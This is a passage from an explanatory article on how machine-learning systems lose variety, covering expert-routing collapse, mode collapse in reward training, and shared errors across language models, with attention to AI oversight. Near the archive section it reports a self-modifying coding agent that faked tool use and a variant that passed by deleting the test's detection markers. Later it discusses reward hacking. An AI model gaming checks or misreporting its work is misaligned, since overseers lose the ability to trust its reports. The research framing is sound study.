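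$$\frac{dy}{dt}=a\tanh\frac{y}{2T}-\gamma y$$

The term $\tanh(y/2T)$ is the difference between the two experts' probabilities. Feedback widens this difference and decay narrows it. Kiselev proved that an even split is stable only if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$.

Suppose $\gamma$ and $T$ are both 1, so the threshold is 2. With a feedback strength of 1.8, any gap between the experts closes. At 2.2 the router settles on a split of about 75% to 25%, and at 3 on about 93% to 7%. The two experts are identical in this model, so which one gets the larger share depends on chance.

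The imbalance also persists after its original cause is removed. With a feedback strength of 3, an outside pull towards the neglected expert has to exceed about 0.41 before the router abruptly switches to favouring that expert.

Kiselev also trained a small network in which two simple experts had to fit a function with two different halves. The router chose one expert for each input and had a built-in bias towards one of them. Without a penalty for imbalance, one expert soon handled nearly every input, and the error rose because that expert could not fit both halves. A small penalty barely helped, but a penalty above a certain size reduced both the imbalance and the error.

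### Why neglected experts return slowly

Routers usually turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes it hard for a neglected expert to recover. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out how long recovery takes. If an expert has a small probability $p$, changing its score hardly affects the system's output, so training pushes the score only weakly. A given change in the score also hardly moves the probability. With two experts, the two effects multiply:

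$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much the system would gain by shifting probability towards the neglected expert. If $\Delta$ is constant, that expert's probability takes about 12 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 5% as it does from 1% to 5%. With more than two experts, recovery can be faster if the router gives its highest probabilities to experts that do badly on the input. The rise from 0.1% can then take as little as about 2.4 times as long as the rise from 1%.

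The experts also learn, which changes the long-run result. In a simplified model with a single target, Xu and colleagues proved that if the experts keep learning, the router ends up giving every expert a probability above zero. But that probability can be tiny, and if the experts learn slowly, the router can come very close to collapse first.

The researchers then tested how quickly a neglected expert recovers in a small language model with six layers and eight experts per layer. They lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, and measured how long it took to return to 5%. In a matched copy of each run, they removed from the training signal the difference between how one class of news text changed the neglected expert's score and how it changed a rival's. Recovery took about 796 steps on average in the unaltered runs, and 44 steps longer without that difference. When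 each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps. These averages count runs that had not recovered after 1,024 steps as taking 1,024. The delays are modest, but they suggest that a neglected expert recovers sooner if some kind of input particularly favours it.

### Balancing the load

The standard countermeasure is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training tries to reduce along with the model's errors. With $N$ experts it is

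$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If four experts each get a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the loss is 1. If one expert gets everything, the loss is 4. If one gets 70% and the others 10% each, it is 2.08.

When the token shares equal the average probabilities, this loss is $N$ divided by the effective number of experts. A loss of 2.08 with four experts therefore corresponds to about 1.9 effective experts. Engineers multiply the loss by a small weight before adding it to the main training objective. If the weight is too small, the loss has little effect. If it is too large, training balances the experts but makes the model worse at predicting text.

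Another method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the system raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. If an overused expert scores 0.50, an underused one scores 0.48, and each bias moves by 0.001 per step, the gap closes after ten steps. This method adds no competing term to the training objective, but Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek, the Chinese company that used it in a large model, found it insufficient alone and got better results by combining it with a weak load-balancing loss.

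In more than 2,000 training runs, with models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, the balancing method and the exact strength of the load-balancing loss made little difference unless the settings were poor. The runs used loss weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, with and without bias steps of 0.001. With fewer than 512 experts, only the combination of the larger weight and the bias steps did noticeably worse. With 512 or more, the bias steps could harm the model. All of these runs used some load-balancing loss, so they don't show that a model can do without it.

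In the same runs, adding experts kept improving prediction, even when the experts' total parameters reached 128 times the number used for any one token. Using two half-sized experts per token also worked better than using one full-sized expert. This may be because, with only one active expert, each token adjusts the router's score for that expert alone, so the router learns less about how experts compare.

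Some designs guarantee a balanced load across experts instead of encouraging it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes two. One treats routing as an assignment problem in which every expert must get an equal load, and in the other, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens. Both need a whole batch of tokens at once, which makes them awkward for a chatbot that writes one token at a time.

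### What forced balance costs

Engineers balance the load across experts largely because experts often sit on different chips, and one overloaded chip delays the rest. Equal loads do not make the experts different from one another or give several experts influence over any single token.

Balancing the use of experts can even reduce variety. Some systems divide the experts into groups, one for each chip, and choose the same number from every group for each token. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, argue that the groups then learn from similar mixtures of tokens and may end up doing the same things, which would make many experts redundant even though all are in use.

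Their alternative spreads the load evenly between groups of experts while encouraging the router to concentrate on fewer experts within each group. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens and compared it with OLMoE-7B, an open model of similar size. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5.6% lower, and its load was 40% better balanced. This suggests that the trade-off between balance and specialisation is at least partly avoidable, although better prediction is only indirect evidence that the experts do different things.

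### The race between pathways in one network

Competition also occurs inside a network that has no separate experts. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022), an early account of this, analyzes a simplified network in which hand-set gates switch pathways on or off for each input. The network has to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. It can learn a separate pathway for each pair of input and output kinds, or send many pairs through a shared one. Either solution could fit the training data perfectly.

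The shared pathway wins because it learns faster. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, there are 100 tasks. At the same starting weights, the middle layer of a pathway that serves all 100 tasks gets a training signal 100 times as strong as in a pathway that serves one task. The layers before and after it get a signal ten times as strong. The shared pathway removes most of the error by the time the slower pathways have begun to learn, so they have little left to correct.

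The shared solution was useful because it could also handle pairs of inputs and outputs that the network had never seen together. It won reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairs. Saxe and colleagues found a similar figure on image tasks built from handwritten digits and small photographs. The shared solution's success also depended on small random starting weights. Networks with large starting weights fitted the training data just as well, but kept separate solutions and failed on new pairs.

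Losing variety is therefore not always harmful, since in this case it produced a more general solution. But the contest favors whatever learns fastest, which may not have the other qualities an overseer cares about.

### How reward training loses correct answers

Companies now train language models extensively on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so the reward favours neither variety nor sameness.

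d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to find out what happens to variety. It contains problems with many correct solutions in five areas, including colouring a graph, reaching a target number with arithmetic, and writing Python code. A program checks whether an answer is correct and also identifies which solution it is. Two answers that differ only in wording count as the same solution, or mode.

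The benchmark measures the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different modes:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of the model's correct answers that use mode $c$. If 90% of a model's correct answers use one mode and 10% use another, its diversity is 0.18 and its effective number of modes is about 1.2. The measure ignores wrong answers, so a model cannot raise it just by being right more often.

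The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reward-training algorithms in each of the five areas. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the algorithm.

Seven leading commercial and open models also showed little variety. They got 99.1% of the answers right on the three easiest levels, but their average diversity was only 0.23. The most varied of the small open models had a diversity of 0.57, although it could answer only 27% of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured 128 graphs eight times each. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the eight attempts at each graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

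Asking the models many more times hardly helped. In the Python tasks, 512 attempts at a problem found only one to four of the several hundred solutions. These results show that strong models have little variety on such tasks, but the researchers could not test the same models before reward training, so the results don't show when the variety was lost. Combining two models' answers gave more solutions than either model alone, since the models had settled on different answers.

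### How chance and feedback remove a mode

Suppose a model gives two correct answers equally often, and seven of its eight samples in one round are correct. Seven is odd, so one answer gets more reinforcement than the other, and the model becomes slightly more likely to give that answer in the next round. This resembles random drift in a small population, except that here a lead tends to reinforce itself.

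Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, isolated the effect by simulating a model that chose among 300 possible responses. Two modes of 20 responses each were correct, and each mode started with a total probability of about 48%. With 8, 16 or 32 samples per step, the two modes' probabilities diverged, generally more with fewer samples. In the limit of unlimited samples, they stayed equal.

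In a larger set of 900 runs, some with modes of unequal size, the researchers counted a mode as under-sampled once its expected number of examples per group fell below one. For groups of eight samples, this means a probability below 12.5%. A mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps in 832 runs, and it recovered within the next 200 steps in only about 22 of them (2.6%).

A rare mode seldom recovers, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model did not write. A mode with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight answers. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, in which learning one answer also changes the probability of many others. But it shows that chance and feedback are enough to eliminate a correct mode, even when both modes receive the same reward.

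### Two other explanations

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the loss of variety to a penalty that many training methods use to keep a model close to its original version. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which is the relative entropy of the new model with respect to the old one. It averages over the new model's answers, so an answer that the new model has almost stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty.

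Suppose the original model used two modes equally, and training reduces one mode's probability to 0.1%. The usual penalty, which averages over the trained model's answers, is about 0.69, and it stays about 0.69 even if the probability falls to one in a million. A penalty that averages over the original model's answers is about 2.8 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. This kind of penalty is called mass-covering because it grows without limit as the probability of any original answer approaches zero.

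Training with the usual penalty led to a single style of solution, while a mass-covering penalty kept several. But models trained with no penalty also lost variety, so the usual penalty cannot be the only cause. In theory, the best possible model under the usual penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the original model, so the penalty does not favour one correct answer over another. Sampling can narrow the range of answers even without the penalty, which is better described as weak protection against that narrowing.

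Another explanation for the loss of variety is that training goes on too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its single-attempt accuracy on two difficult sets of problems barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

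Their argument starts from the formula for solving a problem with success probability $p$ at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model answers a problem correctly one time in eight, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem cannot add it to the problems the model can solve within that many attempts, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. Even a 1% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

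Chen and colleagues trained a version of a model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. This version solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did. They also found that after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems it previously couldn't, but could no longer solve a larger number of others.

Overtraining and sampling feedback are compatible explanations. Longer training gives the feedback more time to act, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which likely answers get more reinforcement. However, they measured which problems a model can solve, not how many ways it can solve each one. A model that solves every problem in only one way would score perfectly on their measure but zero on ModeBench.

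### Remedies for lost answers

Training can store an example of a mode and return to it later if the model stops writing that mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues save one correct example of each mode that the model finds during training, then train on all the saved modes equally. Rare modes therefore get as much weight as common ones in this training, which works somewhat like frequency-dependent fitness.

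With a model of half a billion parameters, the method's main version raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 90% relative to a standard algorithm, and had 1.9 times as many effective modes. In graph colouring, practising modes equally preserved about 0.6 more modes per problem than practising them in proportion to how often the model had found them.

The researchers also tested whether the extra solutions were useful by collecting eight answers to a problem and then removing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with stored examples were more likely to have a valid alternative among the eight. However, the method can preserve only solutions that the model finds at least once, and it depends on a program that can tell solutions apart.

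Li, Galhotra and Cardie took their stored examples from the original model instead. They sampled 128 answers to each training problem and kept up to three different correct ones. They replay a stored answer during training only if the model has become less likely to produce it than the original model was. The table compares this selective replay with other methods on six mathematics benchmarks, using a model with half a billion parameters. The last column gives the share of distinct equations across eight answers.

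| Training method | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Distinct equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.51 |
| Standard reward training | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.44 |
| Bonus for varied correct answers | 5.3% | 18.9% | 0.99 |
| Mass-covering penalty | 24.0% | 45.1% | 0.47 |
| Constant replay of stored answers | 21.7% | 45.3% | 0.46 |
| Selective replay | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.48 |

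Selective replay recovered about 60% of the variety that standard training had lost, without reducing accuracy. The mass-covering penalty recovered less and slightly reduced accuracy. The variety bonus produced answers that differed almost entirely from one another, but nearly all of them were wrong. It did not harm accuracy this way in a model three times as large, so its effect seems hard to predict. The smaller model's result also shows why a measure of variety should count only correct answers, as ModeBench does.

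In the larger model, selective replay raised single-attempt accuracy to 41.2%, compared with 37.9% for standard training. Constant replay kept slightly more variety but reached only 37.6%. Repeating old answers regardless of need can hold back new learning.

To address overtraining, Chen and colleagues give most weight to problems that the model fails in all eight attempts, and none to those it already solves often. On all four benchmarks they used, theirs was the only method tested that solved at least as many problems within 256 attempts as the original model. On one set of olympiad problems, it kept the original model's rate of 78.5%, while a basic algorithm reduced it to 68.7%. But it was less accurate on single attempts, scoring 37.1% compared with 39.6% for a standard method.

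Stopping training early is a simpler way to preserve variety. In one comparison, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered accuracy on one attempt from 38.9% to 36.0%. Variety benefits people who can check many candidate answers, but may not benefit those who read only the first.

Most of these tests used small models and problems with checkable answers. Methods that need a program to identify each solution would be hard to apply to essays or advice, where people may disagree about whether two answers are really different.

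### Keeping old variants in an archive

An evolutionary search can preserve whole systems by keeping an archive of earlier variants, much as stored examples preserve ways of answering within one model. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The search picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent proposes a change to its own code, and the search tests the resulting variant on programming tasks. If the variant still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

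On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest agent, did worse. An archive lets the search return to an earlier agent and try something else after a bad change, which would otherwise affect everything that follows. It can also preserve changes that help only later. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended the method so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, and again found that the archive helped.

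However, all the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive relied on existing language models that the search did not retrain, so they could still share the same blind spots.

The experiments with routers, rewards and archives measured performance and variety. They did not measure how much damage a misaligned component does in a system, or test whether people could oversee a varied system more easily. Equal replay, like fitness sharing, can preserve a trick that merely fools the program checking the answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that a solution may be risky even if it passes the check. Zhang's team saw a related problem when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

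## Measurements of shared errors across models

Several models together do better than one only if they make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often language models get the same questions wrong and found a large overlap, even between models from different companies. These studies cover unintentional mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem, but not deliberate sabotage by one of the models.

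### Why a group can beat its members

The squared error of the average of several models' forecasts equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Statisticians call this identity the ambiguity decomposition. For the same average squared error, models that disagree more therefore produce a more accurate average.

The amount of disagreement among models does not measure how wrong the group is. Suppose two models give rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, and it rains. The variance of the forecasts is 0.01, and the squared error of their average is 0.16. If the models had given 0.1 and 0.3, the variance would still be 0.01, but the squared error would be 0.64. Most of that error is common to both models, so averaging does not remove it and comparing the forecasts does not reveal it.

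The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns the accuracy of majority votes. If nine people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With three such voters, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting reduces accuracy if the voters are usually wrong. If nine independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 27% of the time.

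The theorem depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent. Suppose each of the nine voters is still right 80% of the time, but all nine are wrong on the same tenth of the questions, which accounts for half of each voter's errors. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 90%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The number of effective votes measures how much a panel loses when its errors overlap. If $k$ voters' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and their mean pairwise correlation is $\bar r$, the average error has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar r)/k$. With $n$ independent voters it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when

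$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

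The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and about 67.5% for the average judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority vote, 84.2% to 77.7% on one and 91.2% to 88.7% on the other. Kohli also simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. Their majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the pairs in the first set.

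All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from patterns of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

The panel can still help people who do not have the correct answers. They cannot tell which judge is best, and a vote gives them some protection against picking the worst one, which scored 64.4%. The effective number of votes describes how noisy an average is, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

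### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

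Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. Random choice is a low baseline for this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a vote among models still gives the wrong answer if most of them choose the same tempting option.

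Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for a total agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

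Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Shared errors matter for oversight because companies increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

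Shared errors can also lead many organisations to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared errors may not explain all of the rejections.

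### When a majority loses to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 15 models scored about 74.6% on average, and an equal vote among them beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because the models shared errors and partly because it gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much influence as the strongest.

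In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) also found that uneven quality among models harms a majority vote. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. The majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix.

The result changed when the models were of similar quality. Combining one answer from each of three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. The gain from variety was small enough that one weak model could cancel it.

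### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote, a router that picks a model for each question, and a cascade that tries a cheap model first and passes difficult questions to a better one all output an answer that some member gave. If every member is wrong, the output is wrong too. Chen writes $\beta$ for the share of questions that every member gets wrong, so no such system can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time, a limit called the co-failure ceiling. Choosing among members' answers can therefore improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus $\beta$. The ceiling does not apply to a system that composes a new answer from parts of its members' answers.

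Chen measured the ceiling with as many as 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Questions | Best single model | Every model wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 83.6% | 17 | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 82.5% | 5 | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 84.6% | 0 | 100% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 77% | 10 | 87.3% |

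In mathematics, even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would fail on about one problem in twenty, because none of the answers was correct. In multiple-choice science, at least one model answered each question correctly, so a perfect method could have scored 15 points higher than the best single model.

The contrast comes mostly from the format. If 52 models guessed independently on a question with four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be about one in three million. Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions. No question had been missed by every model when the options were given, but all the models missed the same ten without them (12.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 22%). Five language models graded the free responses and mostly agreed with one another, but judges that share errors could all reject the same correct answer.

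At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models collectively know the answers, though Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

For two models, the error rates and the correlation between the errors determine how often both fail. For three or more, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail, so they are not enough to locate the ceiling. Each group in this table consists of three hypothetical models that each get half the questions wrong, and the errors of any two are independent. Every group therefore has a correlation of zero and three effective votes. When one or two of the three models are wrong, each model is among them equally often.

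| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Majority right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three err independently | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Two are wrong on 75% of questions and none on the rest | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| One is wrong on 75% of questions and all three on the rest | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The ceiling is also why adding models soon stops helping. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each fails independently on a fifth of the rest. Two models would both fail on 8.8% of questions and five would all fail on 5.03%, but adding more could never bring the figure below 5%.

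It is also hard to predict which model will answer a given question correctly. On a mix of easier questions, a perfect chooser among 15 models would have scored 96.7%, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. One trained router captured about 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero, and two stronger routers did worse than the best single model. When Chen asked a language model to route the questions, it sent them all to the best model. Chen concludes that the wording of a question contains little information about which model will be right when the best ones disagree.

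### Choosing models that fail differently

Picking models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one would expect. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model.

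Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out why a lower correlation may make little difference. They studied false agreement, in which two models checking the same false claim both accept it, so no disagreement alerts the overseer. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

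$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but reducing each model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

The researchers tested 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the mean correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the models available only for cross-family pairs were less accurate. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore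 consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share errors. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If each model accepts both claims, the two models must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false, and the method could prove an error rate of at least 2% to 11%. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

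Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the company's name. They compared the way 38 models construct their answers by using a file-compression program. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than it needs for each separately. The distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

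$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

where $C$ is the compressed size. If two texts take 400 and 500 bytes alone and 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. If they take only 520 bytes together, it is 0.24. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from shuffled versions of the texts. The remainder reflects how the texts order and structure their material, beyond their length or their mix of characters.

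The texts were responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and the researchers tested the measure on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs of models whose texts differed more in structure chose the same wrong answer less often, after controls for accuracy and differences in the texts' meaning. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.216, and about half as strong when the researchers used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning barely predicted shared errors when the researchers controlled only for accuracy.

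Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by variety and took the top 200. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. The varied groups also gave slightly more correct answers. This gain is useful to someone who has already decided to run five models, but most of the shared errors remain. Tieman and Markou suggest that the benefit is small partly because today's models differ little from one another.

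### Flawed questions and misleading measures

Errors in a test's answer key can make good models look alike. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong for three of them. A model that scores 60 has 40 apparent errors and one that scores 90 has ten. Up to three of either model's errors may come from the key, which is a larger share for the stronger model. Two strong models will tend to give the same correct answer to the three flawed questions, and a researcher will count these as shared mistakes. This could explain part of the rise in similarity among better models.

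The studies answer part of this objection. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend, though this does not rule out wrong answer keys. Gorbett and colleagues included a dataset of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. Models' errors on it still had a correlation of 0.28 when measured from the models' yes-or-no answers and 0.36 when measured with probes.

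Kohli ran the most checks. Shuffling each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar degree cut the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so how hard the questions were for people explains little of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. The number was 1.99 on a different task, in which the answers did not depend on a poll of people.

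These checks don't rule out that some questions are easy for people but hard for every model. But that would be a real shared weakness that an overseer would want to know about.

The objection is stronger for questions that every model misses, because there are so few of them. Manrique and colleagues examined the five Colombian questions that all 15 models got wrong. One depended on a document the models had not been given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that gave a percentage as thirty in words and ten in figures. If five of Chen's 17 unsolved maths problems were similarly flawed, removing them would lower $\beta$ from 5.2% to 3.7%.

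The choice of measure can also overstate how much models' faults overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three act almost like a single forecaster. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Any two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if the models share no faults.

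A correlation of 0.77 between two forecasters' errors is weak evidence of shared faults, because forecasters who guess independently can have a higher one. Suppose two forecasters pick random probabilities around 0.5, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the events happen half the time, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.04. Both errors include the same outcome, so their correlation is 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86.

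The correlation between the models' errors is the right figure for calculating how much averaging helps. If three models are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their predictions gives an error variance about 85% of a single model's. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault than the correlation.

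Chen also warns against using the wrong correlation to predict how often all models will fail. A common method assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The method needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which was 0.78 for the maths problems. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong marks, which was only 0.53. It therefore predicted that all models would fail on 0.16% of problems, and the observed 5.2% was about 32 times the predicted rate. With the correct correlation, the prediction is 2.1%. The observed rate is still about 2.5 times as high, so some failures are more widely shared than the pairwise correlations suggest.

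### When training searches for shared errors

Reward training is a harder test than a benchmark with fixed questions, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns a high score. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving its answers. Averaging several reward models should reduce this if their errors differ.

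*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested single and combined reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. In one experiment, a language model wrote many summaries of a text, and either one reward model or an average of five picked the best. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% when the five models shared their initial training, and 90% when their initial training was separate. Varying the initial training therefore improved the results more than varying only the later training.

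Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several reward models did not end reward hacking, because all the models in an ensemble rewarded the same tricks. A chatbot trained with an ensemble learned to put about half its answers in list form, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data had that form. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. In a different task that rewarded factual accuracy, the model learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

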